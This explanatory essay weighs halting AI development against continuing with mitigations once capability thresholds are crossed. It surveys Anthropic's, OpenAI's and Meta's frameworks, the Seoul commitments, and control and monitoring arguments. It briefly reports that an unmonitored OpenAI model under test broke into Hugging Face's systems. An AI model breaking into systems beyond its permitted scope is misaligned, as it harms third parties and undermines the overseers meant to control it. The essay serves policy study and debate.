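# Stopping AI Development or Continuing with Mitigations When Capability Thresholds Are Crossed

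## What happens when a model crosses a capability threshold

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how an AI developer will test its most advanced models for the ability to contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if it finds that ability. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, reports that the Forum's members were converging on three categories of catastrophe: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Companies handle most other harms under separate policies.

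Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises to change what it does. People disagree about what that change should be. Some hold that the developer should stop developing the model or refuse to release it. Others would let work continue once the developer has put mitigations in place. Mitigations, or safeguards, include filters against misuse, limits on access, monitoring, and protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A third group would have a developer stop only if its competitors do.

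The dispute used to be about hypothetical models, but it now concerns real ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade AI companies, reports that systems in the first half of 2026 crossed thresholds that the companies themselves considered too consequential to allow release without robust restrictions.

### The parts of a framework

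A framework starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. For biological weapons, the worry is that someone with ordinary scientific training could use a model to make a weapon they could not make alone. Researchers measure "uplift", which is how much the model improves that person's chances compared with working without it.

A capability threshold specifies how capable a model must be for this worry to apply. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. It reached the higher one if it could substantially speed up the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous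 capabilities, includes both thresholds.

The developer next runs a set of tests to evaluate the model's capabilities. These tests have to bring out everything the model can do, since an attacker will try to do the same. Developers therefore test versions that have not learned to refuse harmful requests, and give them tools and extra training. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model might later do in real use.

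In most frameworks, crossing a capability threshold does not by itself halt training or deployment. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. If a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must examine the model more closely and add safeguards. The developer then assesses whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations, is low enough to train the model further or deploy it. Any halt comes at this second stage, if the developer concludes that its safeguards are inadequate.

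The acceptable level of risk depends on the baseline. A developer can hold to a fixed standard, such as the level of risk in 2023, or count only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other developers' models have already created. According to the Forum, a fixed standard may handicap a careful company whose rivals are less careful, while a marginal one allows "risk creep", in which many small additions add up to a large one.

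Capability is not the only thing a company could set a threshold on. In an earlier brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the same body compared four kinds:

- A compute threshold counts the computation that went into training. It is easy to measure and a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation.
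- A risk threshold states a probability of harm. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use the illustration of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Aviation regulators work with figures of this kind. AI developers lack the accident records to estimate them.
- A capability threshold names a dangerous skill. It is the commonest kind, largely because developers can test for it.
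- An outcome-based threshold names a catastrophe and asks how far the model would help bring it about. Meta adopted this approach in its 2025 framework.

### The inability argument

While models were weak, developers could avoid choosing between stopping and relying on safeguards by arguing that the model was unable to cause the harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this the inability argument in *Safety Cases* and explain how to make one properly.

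A red team, a group playing the part of attackers, first lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if the model were unrestricted. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. The developer trains the model to do these tasks, and the model still fails. This shows that the model could not cause a catastrophe only if the training brings out whatever ability the model has, the model will not gain the ability later while it is in use, and the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues consider the last condition hard to justify. Outsiders will combine the model with software that no red team thought of, and the combination may do things that the model alone could not.

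If an inability argument is sound, nobody has to trust the company's filters or the model's motives, and even someone who steals the weights gains nothing dangerous. But the argument won't hold indefinitely, because each more capable model makes it harder to sustain.

An inability argument can also fail before anyone shows that a model is dangerous, because it depends on tests that can rule the danger out. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy reserved for models past the lower weapons threshold, although it had not established that the model was past it. Anthropic explained that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out."

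A developer that wants to continue after this point needs a different argument, and Clymer and colleagues offer three. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe if left unrestricted, but claims that the measures around it prevent this. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the model could do the harm but reliably will not. In a *deference* argument, the developer relies on AI advisers whose judgment is at least as credible as that of human experts. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use these in roughly that order as models grew stronger. They also rated sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and scalability, and none received the top rating on all three. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses the same basic ordering, with a hierarchy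 of inability, control and alignment.

A safety case is a full written argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. AI researchers borrowed the format from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues favour the format for AI, but concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. That concession is a large part of the case for stopping. Those who favour continuing reply that a developer can make a safety case for one model in one setting at a time.

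### What a developer can decide, and how it can respond

Debate about thresholds tends to run on two words, "development" and "deployment", which between them cover at least five decisions.

1. **Further training:** whether to make the model, or its successor, more capable.
2. **Internal deployment:** whether the company's own staff and systems may use the model, for instance to automate AI research.
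3. **Limited release:** whether to give access to selected outside users.
4. **General release:** whether to let the public use the model while the company keeps the weights.
5. **Release of weights:** whether to let anyone download the model and run it themselves.

The last differs in kind from the others because, as METR points out, safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

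Depending on which safeguard fails, a developer may need to stop deployment, further development, or both. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help build a biological weapon. If the developer cannot stop users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improves. Withholding release would not prevent theft, because thieves can steal an unreleased model. This is the simplest reason for a promise to halt development as well as deployment. The Emirati company G42 adopted the same distinction in its framework. It restricts deployment when deployment safeguards are inadequate and pauses further work on capabilities when security is inadequate.

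"Halting development" also needs defining. Buhl and colleagues count applying safeguards as part of development, so by their definition a complete halt would also stop work on making the model safe. Companies use the term more narrowly. Meta's 2025 plan, for example, was to stop developing the model itself while continuing to look for mitigations.

A developer can respond by stopping permanently, pausing until some condition is met, withholding the release, or releasing with mitigations. The permanent stop is mostly theoretical, since none of the clauses on halting development that METR quotes from company frameworks promises one. Microsoft committed to pausing until mitigation practices catch up with the risk. Even Meta's critical level, labelled "stop development", ruled out further development only until the company had found adequate mitigations. Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained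 perhaps the most drastic commitment on paper, to delete a model's weights if the company could neither meet the required security standard nor find an adequate interim measure. Arguments over halt commitments are therefore nearly always about a pause, and about who decides that the condition for ending it has been met.

Withholding a release is milder than stopping development. Amazon promised not to deploy a model if its safeguards could not contain the risks, but under that promise it can continue training. Companies can also combine responses. For example, a company could keep the weights private and offer a filtered version to vetted customers while it trains a successor.

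### From METR's proposal to Seoul

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general scheme in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and if it cannot put them in place quickly, it pauses. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since both could agree to stop if the danger appeared in tests. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, it suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be sufficient or offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also allowed that a developer might continue if its rivals would not stop, an early form of what later became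 escape clauses.

Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build stronger models exceeds its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI published a first version of its framework later that year.

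Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

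The fourth paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, commits the companies, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep its risks below the thresholds. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed this as a promise to halt dangerous models until companies could make them safe, and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

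The surrounding text gives companies considerable discretion, however. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether the residual risk stays below those thresholds. They may define a threshold by the safeguards in place or the deployment setting, as well as by what the model can do. A company could therefore train and release a model of any capability without breaking the Seoul commitments, provided it judged its own safeguards adequate. Because the commitments require a halt when a company judges that its mitigations have failed, they give advocates of stopping much less than the phrase "at all" suggests.

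### How many companies promise to halt

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, when METR last updated its survey. Nine of the twelve stated conditions for halting deployment and eight stated conditions for halting development, but the two groups only partly overlap.

| Conditions stated for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
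| Deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight signatories. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, or from two other large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

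METR's counts are generous. Microsoft clearly promises to pause, but METR also counts NVIDIA for a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and Google DeepMind, in both columns, for passages describing when it will judge a risk acceptable. xAI's conditions for deployment are test scores. The model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' frameworks, found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54 percent on the review's scale, three times the median score.

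The counts are also out of date for the companies that matter most. They use version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the first of these, in February 2026. They also use Meta's 2025 framework, which Meta replaced in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are all in the top row of the table, had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

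## The case for committing in advance to stop

Advocates of a halt commitment want developers to promise in advance to stop developing a model, or to withhold it, once it crosses a threshold. A developer that waits for a dangerous model before choosing a response will have to choose with most of the money already spent and its competitors close behind. Companies give up income more easily while it is still hypothetical, so a company may accept a rule years ahead that it would fight just before a launch. Some companies that pledged to pause for this reason have since weakened their pledges, but many people outside those companies still find the reason persuasive.

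The main reason to commit in advance is to limit motivated reasoning. Whether safeguards are good enough is a matter of judgment, and the people judging usually want to release the model. A rule fixed beforehand, such as no further training until the weights are safe from criminal hackers, narrows the question they have to answer. They can still fool themselves about whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether the security is good enough, but they can't argue that the benefits outweigh the risks this time.

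A stop is also easier to observe than a safeguard. Few outsiders can tell how many attacks a misuse filter catches, while anyone can see whether a company has released a model. This argument is stronger for stopping releases than for stopping training, since a company can start or halt a training run without telling anybody.

A commitment to halt gives everyone in the company who wants the next model a reason to support safety work. For example, if the model can't go ahead until the security team has finished, they have a reason to give that team what it needs. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by an advocate who helped to refine the idea, makes this argument for early policies such as Anthropic's, saying that they reduce risk by creating urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures come too slowly.

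Advocates also hoped that a stop would warn governments. A company that halts its most valuable project because a model has reached a line the company published years earlier gives officials better evidence of danger than one that issues warnings and keeps going. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky shared METR's hope that people with opposing views of the risk could agree on a conditional pause, and he expected such agreement to make good regulation easier to get. He disclosed in the essay that he was married to Anthropic's president. He later joined Anthropic and argued for dropping its pause commitment.

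### Meta's "stop development" level

The plainest wording came from Meta (2025), in version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, published that February. Meta listed six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each it described one or more "threat scenarios", which are essential steps toward the outcome. In one, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network and steals or ransoms its contents, with no human help and for much less than criminals charge for the service. Meta then sorted models into three levels by how much they would help someone carry out such a scenario.

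| Level | Meta's response | What put a model at this level | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | It would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | A small number of experts |
| High | Do not release | It gave significant uplift towards a scenario, but not enough for anyone to carry one out | A core research team |
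| Moderate | Release | It gave no significant uplift | Depended on the type of release |

A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a model reached the high risk level, Meta would keep it inside the company and add mitigations until the risk fell to moderate, and could then release it.

The critical level had a procedure of its own. As soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and investigate, in four steps:

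1. Apply mitigations, to bring the risk down to moderate as far as possible.
2. Look for other barriers that still stand between the scenario and the catastrophe.
3. If there are such barriers, add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and assess the model again.
4. If there are none, keep looking for mitigations, and develop the model no further until adequate ones turn up.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the way Meta defined a scenario. Someone who can carry out difficult laboratory work, for instance, may still be unable to produce a weapon in quantity. If that obstacle remains, the model has not made the catastrophe possible, and Meta would move it down to the high level under the revised framework. This reasoning is fair, but it allowed Meta to respond to a crossed threshold by adding new parts to the test, and a company with a valuable model on hold would look hard for such obstacles.

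Meta's promise to stop had another condition. It applied if a model reached the critical level "and cannot be mitigated", and Meta's table included the same condition in its definition of that level. A model could therefore have the full dangerous ability without triggering "stop development", as long as Meta believed it could contain the risk.

Whether a model counted as critical also depended on "the proposed deployment context". Meta intended to keep releasing model weights openly, and filters do little for a model that anyone can download and alter. The same model might be manageable as a service on Meta's own servers. Meta could therefore take a model out of the critical level by proposing a narrower deployment, without making it any less capable. That might well be the safer outcome, but development would continue.

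Meta's senior managers would also approve the final assessment, because the company considered the science of evaluation too weak to support fixed numerical measures of uplift. Meta promised security against theft only so far as this was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The halt applied only to the model in question. It was also unclear what the halt would stop, because Meta's glossary counted fine-tuning and evaluation as development, and a team looking for mitigations would need to do both.

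Meta still promised to pause on suspicion and not to resume without either a mitigation or a newly identified barrier. On paper that is a real constraint, but a much weaker one than the level's label suggests. It lasted until April 2026, when Meta replaced the framework and dropped its promise to stop development at the critical level.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's commitment was broader and more detailed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people.

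Each level had two sets of measures. Containment measures, mostly security, had to be in place before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. For ASL-3, the containment measures had to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could steal the weights, and ensure that a state could do so only at significant expense. The deployment measures had to be strong enough that leading experts who spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject could not get seriously harmful help out of the model. The promise to pause applied whenever these measures were not ready in time.

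A pause of this kind has to begin before the model becomes dangerous, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It tested models after every fourfold increase and aimed to set the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If a model fell just short of triggering one test, it would be at four sixths, or about two thirds, of the dangerous level by the next, and Anthropic could still stop in time.

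In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and judged the added risk minimal.

When a test did trigger, what Anthropic had to do depended on how ready it was:

- If the containment measures for the next level already existed, it would switch them on and carry on training.
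- If they did not, it would pause training and study the model. Should the test prove to have been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would meet to decide whether to delete them.

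Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep already tested models available to its partners while the pause lasted. These provisions matter because a company that would go bankrupt during a pause can't credibly promise one.

To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic also measured a model's danger against search engines and textbooks, leaving other companies' language models out of the baseline. Meta's uplift studies, by contrast, gave the comparison group access to existing AI models, so a dangerous model already on the market would make Meta's next one look safer.

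The 2023 policy had one exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its reasons public as far as possible. The second version of the policy widened the exception. Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

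In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic ended that commitment on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, because it no longer thought the world would be safer if it stopped alone. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy. The earlier commitment was valuable because it left Anthropic less discretion over whether to pause.

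### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, based the decision on grades. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which included the ability to survive without human help or to carry out AI research. It would rate each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them.

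OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower in every area after mitigation, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. A model that scored high after mitigation would therefore stay inside the company while work on it continued. If a model scored critical after mitigation, OpenAI could work on making it safer but not on making it more capable.

On OpenAI's scale, a model scored high for CBRN weapons if it meaningfully helped anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known type of threat. It scored critical if it did this for anyone at all. One way to score critical for autonomy was to conduct AI research with no human involvement, which OpenAI feared could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. For a model with critical abilities, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it would not begin a critical-risk task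 unless explicitly told to.

A forecast could trigger the rule. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, staff discover a better way of prompting models and calculate that the next model will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity by the time its training is due to finish in six months. OpenAI then stops training it until mitigations can keep the risk at "high". This example shows the case for committing in advance most clearly, because the company stops before the dangerous model exists.

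But because the rule used the score after mitigation, no level of raw ability was enough on its own to stop development or deployment. OpenAI could keep developing a model with critical abilities if it judged that safeguards brought the risk down to high. Restricting a model to trusted customers could count as a mitigation for deployment. OpenAI described pausing as a last resort, "but potentially necessary", and asked its internal Safety Advisory Group for the least disruptive measures that would not compromise safety. The chief executive or a designee could decide without the group, and the board could reverse the decision.

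OpenAI gave up these rules in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the replacement, under which a model at the high level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the critical level also needs them during development.

### Whether a conditional pause is a pause

All three companies had promised to stop until they met a condition. People who wanted AI development to slow down disagreed about how valuable those promises were.

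Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in 2023 that "RSPs are pauses done right." He reasoned that people who call for a pause presumably have some idea of what should end it. They should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition as a rule, because a general call for a pause gives them nothing definite to adopt. Someone who wanted a complete stop could ask for a condition that was essentially impossible to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less enthusiastic. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* he accepted the name "Conditional Pause Commitments" for the documents, but he thought no company had yet come close to a responsible policy for deciding which models to train.

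Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to the word "pause". He argued that Anthropic's security conditions were a checklist of things it already planned to do and could do whenever it chose. He accepted that the work would be expensive, but he could see no situation in which Anthropic would want to continue and be unable to. In his view, the company had only promised to do some security work in a particular order. Hubinger replied that committing to that order meant Anthropic would have to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before the security was ready.

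People bet in a prediction market on whether the security conditions would force Anthropic to pause. Early on, bettors gave a 35 percent chance of a pause lasting at least a month. By April 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that chance had fallen to about zero, although Anthropic's models had improved rapidly and were arguably the best in the world.

Habryka's forecast was right, but it is less clear that the policy failed, because a commitment to stop that works perfectly never has to be used. Anthropic did build its ASL-3 safeguards, and the prospect of a halt may be part of the reason. But requirements that were easy to meet without stopping would have produced the same record, and there is some evidence for this second explanation. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against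 sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with privileged access. Later that month, it began applying the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been.

The argument also depends on what kind of condition a company sets. Engineers know roughly how to protect weights from criminals, given enough money, but nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable model will not turn against its developers. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that meeting the requirements of its higher safety levels might take research breakthroughs, and that evidence of this kind was generally not possible at the time. A promise to wait for a breakthrough could produce a very long pause. But Anthropic had not yet defined those higher levels, so its commitment was firmest at the lower levels, where it was least likely to stop development. It had promised to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models,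 and critics pointed out that it could keep this promise with a definition as strict or as lax as it liked.

Supporters of an immediate pause had a more basic objection to where these policies place the burden of proof. The policies let a company continue until its tests show danger, whereas companies in other hazardous industries must show safety first. Supporters also distrusted any pause that the company itself could end, because the competitive pressure against pausing would be just as strong a reason to resume early. They wanted an outside body to decide, and they wanted weak halt commitments replaced with stronger ones that companies could not rewrite.

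### What critics say Anthropic gave up

When Anthropic dropped the commitment, some of its critics did not want it restored. Mowshowitz observed that almost nobody thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he insisted that people should hold the company responsible for breaking a promise. He did want Anthropic to stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause, but for reasons other than the policy. These critics defended the practice of making such promises and attaching serious consequences to breaking them.

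Trust was the most obvious loss. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's account of the change, aysja wrote that people had relied on the promise in making career decisions. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the details, but never to remove the "if-then" structure altogether. Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict regulation. He added that a commitment is supposed to hold when circumstances become unfavourable.

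Anthropic's own staff conceded some of this. Drake Thomas, an employee who considers the new policy an improvement, wrote that he felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. He agreed that in 2023 and 2024 the company's text and many of its employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. He thought the policy had played some part in recruitment. He rejected the charge about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that if-then rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Karnofsky had long written that he expected the commitments to matter mainly through regulation, and that companies might need escape clauses. He asked for specifics about who had promised what, and said he had seen surprisingly few.

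Anthropic's 2023 policy put the commitment to pause in bold type, which favours the critics' account of what the company conveyed. But the policy also contained a procedure for changing it, with the approval of Anthropic's own board, which favours Karnofsky's account of what the company had strictly promised. Habryka concluded that Anthropic would pause if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea and would otherwise change the policy, though the text never stated this decisive condition.

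Mowshowitz worried as much about the effect on safety work. He expected Anthropic to invest too little in precautions without the threat of having to stop, and he doubted that the embarrassment of missing a published goal would be enough to replace that threat. Chris Painter of METR feared that without fixed thresholds there would be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment prompts alarm. He still welcomed the new policy's emphasis on published risk reports and safety plans.

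Mowshowitz also thought the change would make cooperation harder. Other companies would be less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and those who wanted to press ahead would feel vindicated. He argued that if Anthropic had always meant to stop only if others did, it should have said so at the start, when a clear offer might have given rivals a reason to agree. He also faulted its leaders for rarely telling the public how serious the situation was, and thought that a company abandoning a promise because others won't slow down should have spent the previous years asking them to.

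Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy. As far as he could recall, AI companies had gone back on every promise to do something safe and expensive later, except one that a founder made before selling his company. If he is right, the case for committing in advance fails because nothing enforces the commitment. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's commitment was weakly enforced, because people outside would be angry if the company broke its word, and it had treated doing so as harmful to itself. By his account, Karnofsky took that anger as another reason to stop making hard commitments, even though it had been the only way to enforce them.

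## The case for continuing with mitigations

People who would let development continue also want developers to make commitments before a dangerous model exists, but they want those commitments to be based on the risk that remains after mitigations, not on capability alone. A model's abilities harm nobody until a user misuses them, a thief takes the weights, or the model acts against instructions. If the developer can block those routes well enough, stopping adds little safety and deprives everyone of the model's benefits.

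If a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws were released as a free download, any criminal who wanted it could have it. The same model is much less dangerous if the company checks who its customers are, trains the model to refuse to carry out most attacks, and monitors how customers use it. A rule based only on capability treats the two cases alike. OpenAI draws this distinction in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which notes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

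Many dangerous abilities are also useful. A system that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. Astra, the first model that OpenAI judged to have critical cybersecurity abilities, found and used two unknown flaws during one test, and the company began reporting them to the maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. If attackers will soon get similar abilities from other models, a developer that halts its model leaves defenders less time to repair their systems.

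This argument is weaker in biology, where a defence can take far longer to build than a software patch. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends the same level of protection for model weights in cybersecurity and CBRN weapons, but for different reasons. In cybersecurity, it sees little need for stricter protection because automated defences could limit the damage from a stolen model. For CBRN weapons, it warns that a leak could be highly damaging because some defences are so hard to build, but it recommends nothing stricter because the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

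The defenders' argument is a good reason to give a model to people who repair software, but a much weaker reason to give it to everyone. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work.

A halt can also obstruct safety work. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improved refusal of harmful requests to new training techniques, which a strict ban on further training would have ruled out. OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed safety work on a halted model, but this exemption is hard to apply when the same training makes a model both more capable and better behaved.

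### Acting early and learning from use

Because a halt is expensive, a company has a reason to delay it until the danger is certain, but it can add safeguards gradually and on weaker evidence. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring requirements that increase with a model's capability. For models at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and of any evaluation in which the model uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a lot,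 but a company that only suspects a problem will accept it more readily than it will abandon a training run.

Safeguards can also improve through use, because real users try attacks that no red team thought of. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as highly capable in that area. It added classifiers with GPT-5.6 that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and with Astra it improved the safeguards' ability to follow a user across several conversations.

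OpenAI made the general argument in 2023, writing that "we cannot simply do less" and that safety work had to keep learning from deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, saw big advantages in this approach but thought its greatest danger was that a company might fail to anticipate what was coming exactly when abilities jump.

In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company bases its safeguards on its estimate of a model's ability, the safeguards will be too weak when the estimate is too low. Halt commitments have the same weakness, because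 a company that underestimates a model won't halt if it doesn't realize the model has crossed the threshold.

Learning from failure also requires that people can recover from it. OpenAI can patch a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its refusals, but it could not undo an engineered pandemic. OpenAI accepts in its framework that new kinds of harm may require significant safeguards before they first occur.

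### OpenAI's rules since April 2025

The second version of the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its two thresholds are High, for a model that significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical, for a model that brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
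|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
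| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

When a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, the company can keep developing it under security controls but cannot deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use. For AI self-improvement, its guidelines for a High model list only security controls.

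At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework therefore combines a rule for continuing at High with a stop at Critical that gives way to a rule for continuing once those measures are specified.

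In April 2025, OpenAI's framework described safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. If a model had reached Critical before the update, the framework would have required OpenAI to halt development. But OpenAI could have ended the halt by writing a standard for Critical safeguards and then judging that it had met that standard.

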